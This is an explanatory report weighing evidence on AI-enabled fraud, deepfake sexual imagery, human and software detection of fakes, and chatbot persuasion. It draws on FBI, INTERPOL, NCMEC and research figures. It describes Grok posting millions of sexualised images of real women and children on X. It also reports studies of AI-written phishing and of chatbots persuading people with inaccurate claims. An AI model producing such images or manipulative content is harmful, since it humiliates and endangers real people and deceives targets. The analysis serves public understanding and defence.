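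Criminals seldom need video to rob a company. About 99% of the $3.05 billion that victims lost to business email compromise came from complaints that did not mention AI. INTERPOL describes a workers' union in Massachusetts that lost $6.4 million in 2023 because of a forged email that appeared to come from its investment manager. That is a quarter of the Arup loss, and the fraudsters did not have to fake a face or a voice. A woman whom Gallup interviewed said that her father was busy with his company's payroll when someone posing as an employee emailed him to ask for a change to the employee's bank details. He made the change immediately, without looking for proof, so a fake video would not have helped the fraudster.

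Faking video is worth the effort mainly when the target is suspicious and the sum is large, and even then a cloned voice might sometimes be enough. INTERPOL says that criminals in Asia and the Pacific have imitated the voices of chief executives and finance chiefs during live phone calls in high-value cases, and the FBI says that criminals use cloned voices to request wire payments. Neither organisation says how often such calls succeed. Without knowing how many fake video calls fail, we cannot tell whether they are a reliable way to defraud companies or whether Arup was an exception.

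### How much do AI-written messages add?

Phishing and spoofing led to 191,561 complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other crime. Only 803 of those complaints mentioned AI, and their losses totaled $10.3 million. These figures probably understate the importance of AI-written text, because people rarely notice it and because phishing is often an early step in another crime. If a stolen password leads to a forged invoice, the victim may file a complaint about the invoice rather than the phishing.

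Experiments give a better idea of what AI adds at this step. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured how many participants clicked a link in phishing emails. The rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person could revise.

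AI had therefore caught up with the experts by late 2024 but had not clearly overtaken them. A gang with skilled writers would mostly save time and money by using it, while a gang whose own emails were no better than the control group's might get more than four times as many clicks. But someone who clicks a link may still stop before typing in a password or sending money.

Personal details seem to explain part of the emails' success. About 40% of people who received AI emails said personalisation made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% of those who received the experts' emails and none of the control group.

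Two experiments from 2026 also suggest that people find AI phishing convincing, although both relied on participants' judgements. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written emails, and another group with about the same knowledge of phishing rated examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The first group rated its emails as somewhat more realistic. Participants tended to be less suspicious of AI emails that were more personal and whose senders seemed more credible.

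*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measured the effect of personalisation using 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages at four levels of personalisation. Participants chose the option to open the link in 36.9% of responses. On a 0–100 scale, the most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personalised. The odds of choosing to open the link rose by about 28% with each level, so they would roughly double from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1).

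These results support early warnings about tailored phishing, but they don't show how much extra money criminals make. AI wrote every message in *Engineered Persuasion*, so there were no human-written messages for comparison. People rating emails in a study may also be more or less careful than they would be with a full inbox.

Romance scams rely on text for much longer. One kind is romance-baiting, or pig-butchering, which ends in a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes how trafficked or coerced workers in scam compounds each manage dozens of conversations at once. A language model might be able to replace these workers, because their job is to write messages and a model does not need a building that police can raid. The researchers wanted to know whether AI agents could win more trust than human operators and get people to comply with their requests more readily.

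An advantage in trust would matter because trust persuades victims to invest, but its effect on losses would depend on the gang. A gang that already forces hundreds of people to work may gain less from a persuasive model than a small group with no workers, which could use the model to hold as many conversations as a scam compound. INTERPOL says that AI agents can now plan and carry out entire fraud schemes, from researching victims to setting a ransom. If that becomes common, text models could increase losses mainly by letting more people become fraudsters, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than before.

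The FBI's figure of $19 million in losses from AI-related romance and confidence fraud is a poor measure of the harm from romance scams that use language models. About a quarter of it seems to come from distress scams. Someone who has chatted with a language model for weeks may never find out that it wasn't a person, and when a romance ends in a fake investment, the FBI may well count the complaint as investment fraud.

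### What human callers and typists take without AI

Losses to live callers provide a baseline for judging what voice clones add. Victims reported losing $2.1 billion to technical support fraud and $798 million to government impersonation in 2025, according to the FBI. Complaints that mentioned AI account for only 0.9% of this combined $2.9 billion, which is more than three times the losses from all AI-related crime. The FBI does not say how many of these frauds took place by phone, and some callers may have read from scripts that a chatbot wrote. Still, Gallup found that victims named phone calls more often than any other channel as the main way the scammer communicated with them.

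One woman told Gallup that she had posted online about her missing cats. Someone claiming to be from the sheriff's department then phoned and transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who wanted about $780 for surgery. She said the callers "had the perfect answer" to every question she asked. Nothing in her account required AI. She had no idea what the real vet sounded like, so the callers didn't have to imitate a voice. They needed a public post, a plausible story and the ability to respond to her doubts.

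Human fraudsters can also take very large sums. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in 2025 in which victims of technical support and government impersonation scams gave cash or precious metals to couriers who came to their homes. The losses came to $312 million, around 60 times the total for distress scams, or about $430,000 per complaint.

INTERPOL's assessment says that AI-enabled schemes are 4.5 times more profitable than others, a figure that seems to measure the uplift from AI directly. INTERPOL's press release (2026) lists this as a key finding without naming a source, but the assessment credits Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency. Burns Koven (2026) explained the calculation to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Chainalysis looked for cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools. Those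 scams took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams with no such payments.

Those are revenues, not profits, and AI may not have caused the difference, since large gangs can afford more tools of every kind. Burns Koven also reported that scams with phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk 238 times. If such ratios measured cause and effect, a phishing kit would be worth about 150 times as much as AI, which is hard to believe. Some scams in the comparison group probably also used free chatbots or paid for AI by other means. The AI sellers offered face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, so the AI figure does not show which modality brought in the money.

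The FBI's total for reported internet crime losses rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, and none of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported in 2025 would have happened without AI, AI would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase. The real share could be larger if victims failed to notice some uses of AI. It would be smaller if many of the same criminals would have stolen the money anyway, as the success of human callers suggests they would.

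Records from scam centres could provide better evidence. After a raid, investigators could compare what the same teams earned before and after they began using a chatbot, a voice clone or face-swapping software, adjusting for changes in how many workers they had and how many people they contacted. If income rose sharply when the teams adopted chatbots but hardly changed when they added fake video, investigators could attribute most of the investment losses to text.

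## Why did fabricated sexual images spread so widely?

Fabricated sexual images spread widely because people can make them from one ordinary photograph, and because the images can harm the person shown even when nobody thinks they are real. Forecasts centred on elections gave this abuse little weight, although it was already the main use of deepfake video in 2019. Victims then were mostly celebrities, but many in the records from 2025 and 2026 are children, and classmates often made the images.

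### The Grok episode

On 29 December 2025 the social media platform X began letting users alter real photographs with the chatbot Grok. Users flooded the chatbot's account with requests to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Grok posted them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

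The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. It used AI to help classify them and found that about 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that an estimated 23,000 of these showed children, or one every 41 seconds.

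Sampling error would rarely move the 3 million total by more than about 1%, because the sample was so large. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could easily be a fifth too high or too low. A bigger uncertainty is what "sexualised" covers, since a picture of someone in a bikini is very different from one that shows her naked. We also can't tell from the totals how many different people appeared in the images, or how many of them were real.

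The chatbot Grok made fabricated sexual images and published them on X in one step, and many of the victims probably used X. Previously, someone who wanted to humiliate a woman this way had to find a specialised app, then post the result somewhere she or her acquaintances would see it. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

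It is unclear how much of this abuse would have happened without Grok. Some users would have gone to other apps, but many were probably joining in with what they saw others doing and would not have looked for another app. The large number of requests in the first days suggests that inconvenience had been deterring many people.

### How many victims are there?

The best evidence on teenagers comes from a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024, before the Grok episode. *Deepfake Nudes and Young People*, published by the American child-safety charity Thorn, found that one in eight personally knew someone who had been a target before turning 18. Education Week (2025) reported that one in 17 had been targets themselves.

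Those two results are hard to reconcile. If victims were spread evenly, a teenager who knew 50 others would have about a 95% chance of knowing at least one victim. Perhaps most victims tell hardly anyone, or a few schools have many victims and most have none. Some respondents may also have read the question about themselves more broadly than the one about other people. Only about 70 respondents said they had been targets, so a few broader readings would noticeably change the result.

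Reports to helplines give much smaller numbers. In the UK, children can ask the Report Remove service to take down sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to flag an image as a suspected fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Some of the rise may be due to more children noticing the new option, and the count includes images edited without AI.

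Most victims almost certainly never contact the service. If just 1% of the UK's roughly four million 13- to 17-year-olds had been victims, there would be 40,000 of them, about 100 times the number of reports in 2025.

The largest published figure overstates how much AI-made abuse material was reported. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the American public, got 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. But according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of them came from an Amazon division that was checking AI training data for existing abuse material. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-made images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the "generative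 AI" reports from the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-made abuse material. Journalists and politicians had cited those reports for six months as evidence of a surge in such material.

Another 182,000 of the 2025 reports concerned people who possessed AI-made abuse material, made it or tried to make it. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, only about 7,000 of these involved users who had generated or possessed such material. About 30,000 were attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and written instructions, and 145,000 involved people using AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file. In a further 133,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played.

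Companies also miss a lot of AI material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while reporting companies had marked just over 11,000. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025, but the true number is probably higher because many victims are never identified. In many of the identified cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

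Childlight, a research institute that studies child sexual abuse, wants separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). At present, one total may include both a girl's photograph altered by her classmates and an image of a child who doesn't exist. The available figures also cover children better than adults, because American law requires companies to report child abuse material that they discover, but not sexual fakes of adults.

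### Still images or video?

Whether video or still images came first depended on the victim. Doctored photographs are older than AI, but the first AI fakes to draw wide attention were videos of celebrities. At first, making a custom video could require hundreds of photographs of the target, which probably protected many private individuals. Once a single photograph was enough, people could make sexual still images of almost anyone they knew. AI-made child abuse material was mostly still images at first, and video became common only in 2025.

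The Internet Watch Foundation's counts of realistic AI-made child abuse material show how quickly this happened.

| Period | AI still images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not given |

The 2024 figure for still images is the two-year total of 15,036 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the other numbers. The 2026 figure comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

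Video accounted for all of the growth in 2025, while the number of still images fell by about a third. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation think some offenders switched to video when several freely downloadable video models came out that year. That would explain the fall, but offenders did not abandon still images for long, as the number rose sharply in 2026. The fall may also reflect where the analysts were looking, which the foundation says affects its counts.

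The increase in video is too large to explain that way. The Japan Times reported that the foundation found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. The annual total implies another 2,157 in the second half, so the number was still rising quickly. The videos were also more extreme than the AI still images, with about 65% falling into the most severe category in British law, compared with no more than a third of the stills.

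Even in these counts, the size of the increase depends on whether one counts reports or files. The number of reports containing realistic AI material rose 154%, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, while the number of files rose by only about a seventh. The average report therefore contained about 36 files in 2024 but 16 in 2025.

AI material still made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images. Some children appeared in many of them, because people who make these images often produce large sets showing the same child.

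Still images are probably much more common than video in sexual misuse overall. The Grok images alone outnumber the foundation's AI videos by hundreds to one, though the comparison is rough because the Grok total includes legal pictures of adults. In the older collection of press reports by Marchal and colleagues, sexual material showing adults was split evenly between still images and video, but journalists may have been more likely to report on videos of famous people than on photographs passed around a school.

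Fabricated sexual videos may become as common as still images, because some apps that used to alter only photographs can now turn them into sexual videos. Forecasters who warned about video were therefore partly right about sexual abuse. But victims of still images may suffer just as much, so anyone who waited for video to improve would have missed most of the harm.

### Harm that doesn't depend on belief

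The Arup theft would have failed if the employee had learned in time that the colleagues on the call were fake. A girl whose classmates share a fabricated nude picture of her knows it is fake, and her classmates may know too, but they can still laugh at it, pass it on and make her dread going to school.

Report Remove offers some evidence for this. All 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved at least one image that the child believed was fake, and the children still wanted help. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that children who contact its helpline about such images are often frightened and ashamed. They may partly fear that other people will believe the images, so these reports cannot show how much harm would remain if everyone knew the images were fake.

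Extortion depends more on people believing that an image is real, but the victim doesn't have to believe it. In the usual form of financial sextortion, an offender uses a fake account to persuade a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then threatens to publish it unless he pays. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a picture, so the offender made a fake one and used it to demand real ones. AI therefore lets offenders continue after a refusal that could previously have stopped them.

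Nobody knows how often offenders use fabricated pictures for financial sextortion. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, but it does not say how many involved fabricated pictures. It knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after becoming victims of financial sextortion. If AI lets offenders threaten even a small share of the children who would once have been safe because they refused to send pictures, the added harm could be severe.

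Misuses differ in who has to believe the fake, and so in how much it helps to expose it.

| Misuse | Who has to believe the fake | Effect of proving it fake |
|---|---|---|
| Video call from a false colleague | The employee who pays | Prevents the theft, if the proof comes in time |
| False recording of a candidate | Voters | Removes much of the harm, if voters hear about it |
| Sexual image shared among classmates | Nobody | Stops false rumours but may not stop the humiliation |
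| Threat to publish a sexual image | Nobody, though the victim may fear that others will | Weakens the threat but may not end it |
| Abuse material showing a real child | Nobody | Does little for the child |

Realism still matters when nobody is deceived. People who seek out abuse material may prefer images that look real, and a victim's classmates can dismiss a crude picture more easily. But a fabricated picture can humiliate someone as long as they are recognisable, and AI could produce recognisable pictures long before it could fool a careful observer. Forecasters who assume this harm will begin only when fakes become undetectable will therefore predict it years too late.

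A fabricated sexual image can also do harm with a much smaller audience than a political fake. It can hurt the victim in a group chat of 20 people they see every day, while a political fake usually has to reach thousands of voters to have any chance of affecting an election, and journalists may expose it on the way. Because nobody outside the group chat needs to see the sexual image, the platform may never notice it and the case may never enter a database.

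Forecasters should therefore ask whether the harm depends on deceiving anyone. This question also helps in judging campaign advertisements that viewers recognise as AI-made. Fraud normally requires the victim to believe a false story, but victims of extortion may pay to suppress a picture they know is fake.

The reason these images spread also affects which defences are worth paying for. Detection software can protect a bank employee who is unsure about a caller, but it is less useful to the victim of a sexual fake, who already knows the picture is fake. She needs other people to stop making and sharing it, so restrictions on image generators and quick removal are likely to help her more. Removal is also limited, because a platform can delete a public post but not the copies classmates have saved on their phones.

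## Are cloned voices and text harder to recognise than video, and more persuasive?

Fake text is harder to recognise than fake audio or video because it contains the fewest clues. In experiments with software from 2023, cloned voices were harder to recognise than fake video with sound. Video generators have since improved so much that people are about equally bad at recognising cloned voices and silent AI video. A fake that is hard to recognise is not necessarily persuasive. People believe a video a little more readily than a transcript of it. The best evidence for persuasive AI text comes from long conversations with chatbots.

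### The same speech as text, audio and video

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) compared the modalities in experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In the first, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real. Half were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, an audio recording, a silent video or a video with sound. Participants correctly judged 57% of the transcripts, 64% of the silent videos, 81% of the audio recordings and 86% of the videos with sound.

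A voice actor spoke the fake speeches, so the 81% accuracy for audio measures how well people recognise an impressionist. The third experiment, with 1,006 people, used synthetic voices instead. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. The order stayed the same, but audio's lead over text shrank from 24 percentage points to seven. Part of that drop may be because the researchers had also stopped telling participants whether each answer was right.

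Text came last because a transcript has no sound or image that could seem wrong. Participants had to decide whether Biden or Trump had really spoken the words, and they could only judge by whether the politician would say such a thing. This has little to do with AI, since a human forger could have written the words just as well.

Synthetic voices fooled people more often than human impressionists did. In the second experiment, 302 people watched videos with sound and recognised 83% of the deepfakes in which an actor imitated a president, but 72% of those with a synthetic voice. This weakens the argument that the man behind the Biden robocall could simply have hired an impersonator, because more listeners might have noticed.

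The fake videos in these experiments mostly showed real footage with altered lip movements, and flaws in the picture helped viewers to spot them. Video without such flaws can make a false voice more believable. In the fourth experiment, participants heard either a president or an actor reading the same words. They recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only 75% of the time when his voice accompanied genuine footage of the president.

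Groh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Barari and colleagues, who found no difference between video, audio and text in how well people told real political clips from fake ones. That experiment used only six deepfakes, and some were easy to spot. When Groh's team reused the clips, participants recognised the two Trump deepfakes as fake 97% of the time.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs software, which was also used to make the Biden robocall. They used two short recordings of each person and recruited 604 listeners for two tests.

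In one test, cloned voices were convincing, but not quite as convincing as the real speaker. Researchers played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener said this for every pair of genuine clips from one speaker, and for only 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

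In the other test, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones but mistook 33% of the genuine voices for clones. With that error rate, listening for a fake would be almost useless in everyday life. If one call in 100 came from a clone, a listener this accurate would suspect about 33 of the 100 calls, and only about 2% of those suspicions would be correct.

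*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is a larger study from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about genuine clips and fakes from 138 voice systems. The game repeated the design of *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), which had 472 players and 13 systems. Between the two studies, accuracy on fake clips fell slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

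The figure for fakes combines results from good and bad systems. Players recognised 75% of the clips from one older type of speech software but only 61% of those from commercial services, and the lower figure matches the result for ElevenLabs clones. It is also more relevant to fraud, because criminals can easily buy the better voices.

### The newest video generators

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. About 118 students watched five-second clips without sound. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the genuine clips. They had recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two collections made with older techniques.

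The students could tell fake clips from genuine ones to some extent. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, which the paper describes as barely above chance, but only 24% of the genuine ones. Their accuracy on fake and genuine clips averaged 64%, the same as for the listeners who judged ElevenLabs clones.

Detection rates varied greatly between generators. Students recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine as fake, but only 25.2% of those from LTX 2.3, a freely downloadable model that was used to animate frames from real recordings. They called genuine clips fake almost as often, so they could barely tell the LTX clips from real footage.

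Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips of nature, historical scenes and film-like scenes. Overall accuracy was 60%. Participants recognised as AI-generated 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions, but 79% of those that animated a still image, apparently with an earlier version of LTX. The fall from 79% to 25% suggests rapid progress, although the two studies showed different subjects to different viewers.

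In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults judged whether silent clips of everyday scenes were real or AI-generated. The study took place in November 2025, and the fakes came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. They had predicted their average score almost perfectly, but they overestimated their rank against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain of their individual judgements were more willing to share the clips.

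| Study | Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, second experiment | Video with a synthetic voice | 72% | 86% | 79% |
| Müller and colleagues | Audio from 13 systems | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Audio from ElevenLabs | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong | Audio from 138 systems | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video | 57% | 64% | 60% |
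| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video | 53% | 76% | 64% |

The scores for audio and recent silent video overlap, so they don't support a general claim that voices are harder to recognise. Müller and Choong also cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which people did better with audio (62%) than with deepfakes overall (55.5%). Still images may be harder to recognise than either. Barrington and colleagues cite experiments in which people could not tell AI-generated portraits from real ones.

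Viewers in the three recent video studies heard no sound, although Veo 3 can generate speech that matches the speaker's lips. A voice might help viewers notice a flaw, as it did in the experiments with political speeches, or make the clip more convincing. Researchers could test this by playing clips from the newest generators with sound to some people and playing only the audio to others.

### Are people losing trust in genuine recordings?

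Müller and Choong interpret their results as showing that people hear the flaws in fake speech as well as they did in 2021 but have become more likely to doubt real speech.

Their numbers only partly support this. If listeners had kept the same ability and merely become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, because a suspicious listener calls more of everything fake. Instead they caught slightly fewer. Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

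d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine clips called fake).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means listeners cannot tell real clips from fake ones. The published percentages give a d′ of about 1.2 for 2021 and 0.9 for 2026, so listeners had become worse at telling them apart. They had also become slightly more suspicious, since in an equal mix of real and fake clips, the share they called fake would have risen from 50% to 54%.

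Even that change may not reflect the public's attitudes, because the two games used different genuine clips. The first game took its clips from one research dataset and the second from three, including one of recordings collected outside the laboratory. Some of the newer clips may have sounded odder. The second game also counted people who had played as few as five rounds, whereas the first required ten. Players improve with practice, so including more beginners would have lowered the later scores. Playing the 2021 clips to listeners today would show how much of the drop reflects a change in listeners.

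Video studies give no clear sign of general distrust either. The students who watched the newest generators' clips recognised about three-quarters of genuine footage. The averages in *Synthetic Realities* imply that its participants called slightly under half of all clips AI-generated, when exactly half were, although the paper concludes that people tend to assume video is synthetic. Participants recognised only 48% of genuine nature clips, so they seem to have distrusted beautiful scenery more than video in general.

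There is better evidence that a reminder about deepfakes can make people doubt real recordings. In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues showed an obviously altered video to some participants at the start and to others at the end. Those who saw it at the start voiced suspicion more often, by about 7.4 percentage points for fakes and about 6.3 points for genuine speeches, though the increase for fakes could be due to chance. The reminder seems to have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling fakes from genuine speeches.

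### Can software do better?

Researchers often score a detector by how likely it is to rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors trained on an older collection of altered faces. The detectors scored 76% to 94% on a familiar kind of deepfake, but only 44% to 70% on clips from seven new generators.

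Outdated training explains much of this failure. Retraining one of the best detectors on clips from a single new generator raised its average score from 76% to 82%, and it scored at least 93% on three commercial generators it hadn't been trained on. But retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average to 72%, so retraining on recent fakes doesn't reliably help.

The audio detector in the 2026 Fraunhofer game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from systems that work like language models, which people also find among the hardest to recognise. Müller, who is also affiliated with the detection company Resemble AI, and Choong compare the overall score with 95.5% in the 2021 game and call detection stable. Such scores call for caution, because a detector that scored 95% in the earlier paper had learned that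 genuine clips in the dataset tended to begin and end with silence. After the researchers cut the silence, a detector did only about as well as people.

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) conclude in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* that detecting voices still lags behind detecting images and video. The scores above seem to show the opposite, but they compare an audio detector that had up-to-date training with video detectors that did not. A fair test would run both kinds of detector on fakes from systems released after the detectors' training ended.

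Detectors can be more accurate than people even when both make mistakes. In *Unmasking Illusions* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024), all five detectors outperformed 110 people on the same 40 video clips with sound. Detectors and people can also make mistakes on different clips. The LTX clips that the students found hardest were among the easier ones for several detectors.

Timing may be the greater problem for software that detects fake audio. A video platform can scan an upload before anyone watches it, but a fake phone call does its damage while the victim is listening. Barrington and colleagues note that most detection tools do not work in real time, and that monitoring private calls would raise serious privacy concerns. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to identify fraud, because honest people also write emails with chatbots.

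### Does video persuade more than text?

A message can be believable without changing anyone's mind. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured believability and persuasion separately. They recruited 7,609 Americans and used 72 genuine clips from political advertisements and from popular COVID-19 videos. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received nothing.

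In two studies, people who watched a video were more likely than people who read text to believe that the events had really happened. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations in one study and 0.28 in the other, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 61st. Video's advantage in changing attitudes was smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 54th percentile.

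That advantage is small in absolute terms, but so was the effect of the text. Reading a transcript changed attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations in the first study and 0.14 in the second, compared with receiving nothing. Video therefore had roughly twice the effect of text. The comparison may have favoured video, since a well-written article is usually more compelling than a transcript.

For fraud, belief probably matters more than persuasion. An employee who believes the finance chief ordered a payment doesn't need to be persuaded that the payment is a good idea. So video could be more useful to a fraudster than to a propagandist, provided the fake has no obvious flaws.

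Groh and colleagues summarise several experiments with political deepfakes, which had mixed results. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its text alone, and a deepfake of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than misled. Deepfake videos created no more false memories than the same false stories in writing. But in an experiment with three false news stories, people found the video versions more credible than text or audio. Sun and colleagues cite another study in which people were more willing to share video deepfakes than audio deepfakes or cheapfakes. These studies give no sign that audio is especially persuasive.

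### How persuasive are chatbots?

One clear strength of text is that a chatbot can respond to each person's objections at length. Large studies published in 2025 found that chatbots could shift voters' preferences and that giving people information was especially effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared chatbots with skilled people in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants.

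The chatbots' opponents included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Talking to a debater moved participants' opinions on British policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

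The chatbots' main advantage was speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Chatbots limited to human speed and reply length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed people's minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

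A spoken chatbot would probably lose much of this advantage, because 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. Text may therefore suit AI better than voice when it argues by making many claims. But every conversation in these experiments was written, so they do not show that text persuades more than audio or video. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite recent research that found political messages slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

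The chatbots' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, typically ten months later. That matters for a political campaign that starts early, but much less for a fraudster who needs a victim's trust for one afternoon. Unlike the audience for most propaganda, the participants were paid volunteers who typically stayed in the conversation for 14 minutes. Those conditions are closer to a romance scam, in which the victim wants to keep talking, than to a political post that people scroll past.

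### Would people do as well outside the laboratory?

Most recognition experiments ask people directly whether something is fake, a hint that targets of fraud don't get. In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues instead asked 200 people to write down what came to mind after each speech, and counted how often they mentioned a possible fake.

| Modality | Suspicion of fake speeches | Suspicion of genuine speeches |
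|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |

Another group, asked directly to judge similar deepfake videos, recognised 72% of them. People who were not looking for fakes noticed fewer than half as many. They hardly distinguished fake audio from genuine audio, which is the best evidence here that people can miss voice clones when they don't expect them. Hashmi and colleagues describe a similar result from a study that played people voice messages on the pretext of testing how user-friendly the messages were, in which nobody reacted to the fake ones.

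The clips of ElevenLabs clones were also clean digital recordings, while a traditional telephone line removes most sound above about 3,400 hertz. This loss may hide small flaws in a clone, but can make a real person sound strange. Many listeners said they had used background noise as a clue, although the amount of noise had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

Knowing the speaker could make a cloned voice easier or harder to recognise as fake. Most experiments on voice clones use strangers' voices, and a mother may notice something wrong with her daughter's voice that a stranger would miss. Hashmi and colleagues cite research in which people recognised fakes better when they knew the person shown. But a caller who is crying, or claims to have been in an accident, gives the mother a reason to excuse a voice that sounds slightly wrong.

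It is also unclear whether older people, whom family emergency scams often target, are easier to fool. Accuracy fell with age in the 2021 Fraunhofer game. There was no such trend in the 2026 game, but its published comparison stops at age 49. Age made no significant difference in the ElevenLabs experiments, which included listeners as old as 77.

None of these experiments frightened or hurried its participants, so they provide no direct evidence on the common and plausible view that phone scams succeed because fear and urgency stop people from checking. The persuasion experiments are only slightly more relevant than the recognition tests. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts, but they were discussing public policy, and nobody thought a relative was in danger.

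Researchers could test the effect of urgency without distressing anyone by giving participants real money and a series of payment requests, some genuine and some fake, as text, voice messages or video. Half the participants would have 30 seconds to decide, and half would have ten minutes to investigate. If time pressure explains the danger of fake voices, the extra time should prevent more losses from voice messages than from text. Fear is much harder to study, because it would be cruel to convince someone that their child had been kidnapped.

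### Are text and audio harder to verify?

Fake text is hard to recognise because it contains fewer clues than audio or video, but it is often easy to check. The recipient can usually read it again, show it to a colleague or call the supposed sender. Successful email fraud often depends on nobody taking those steps.

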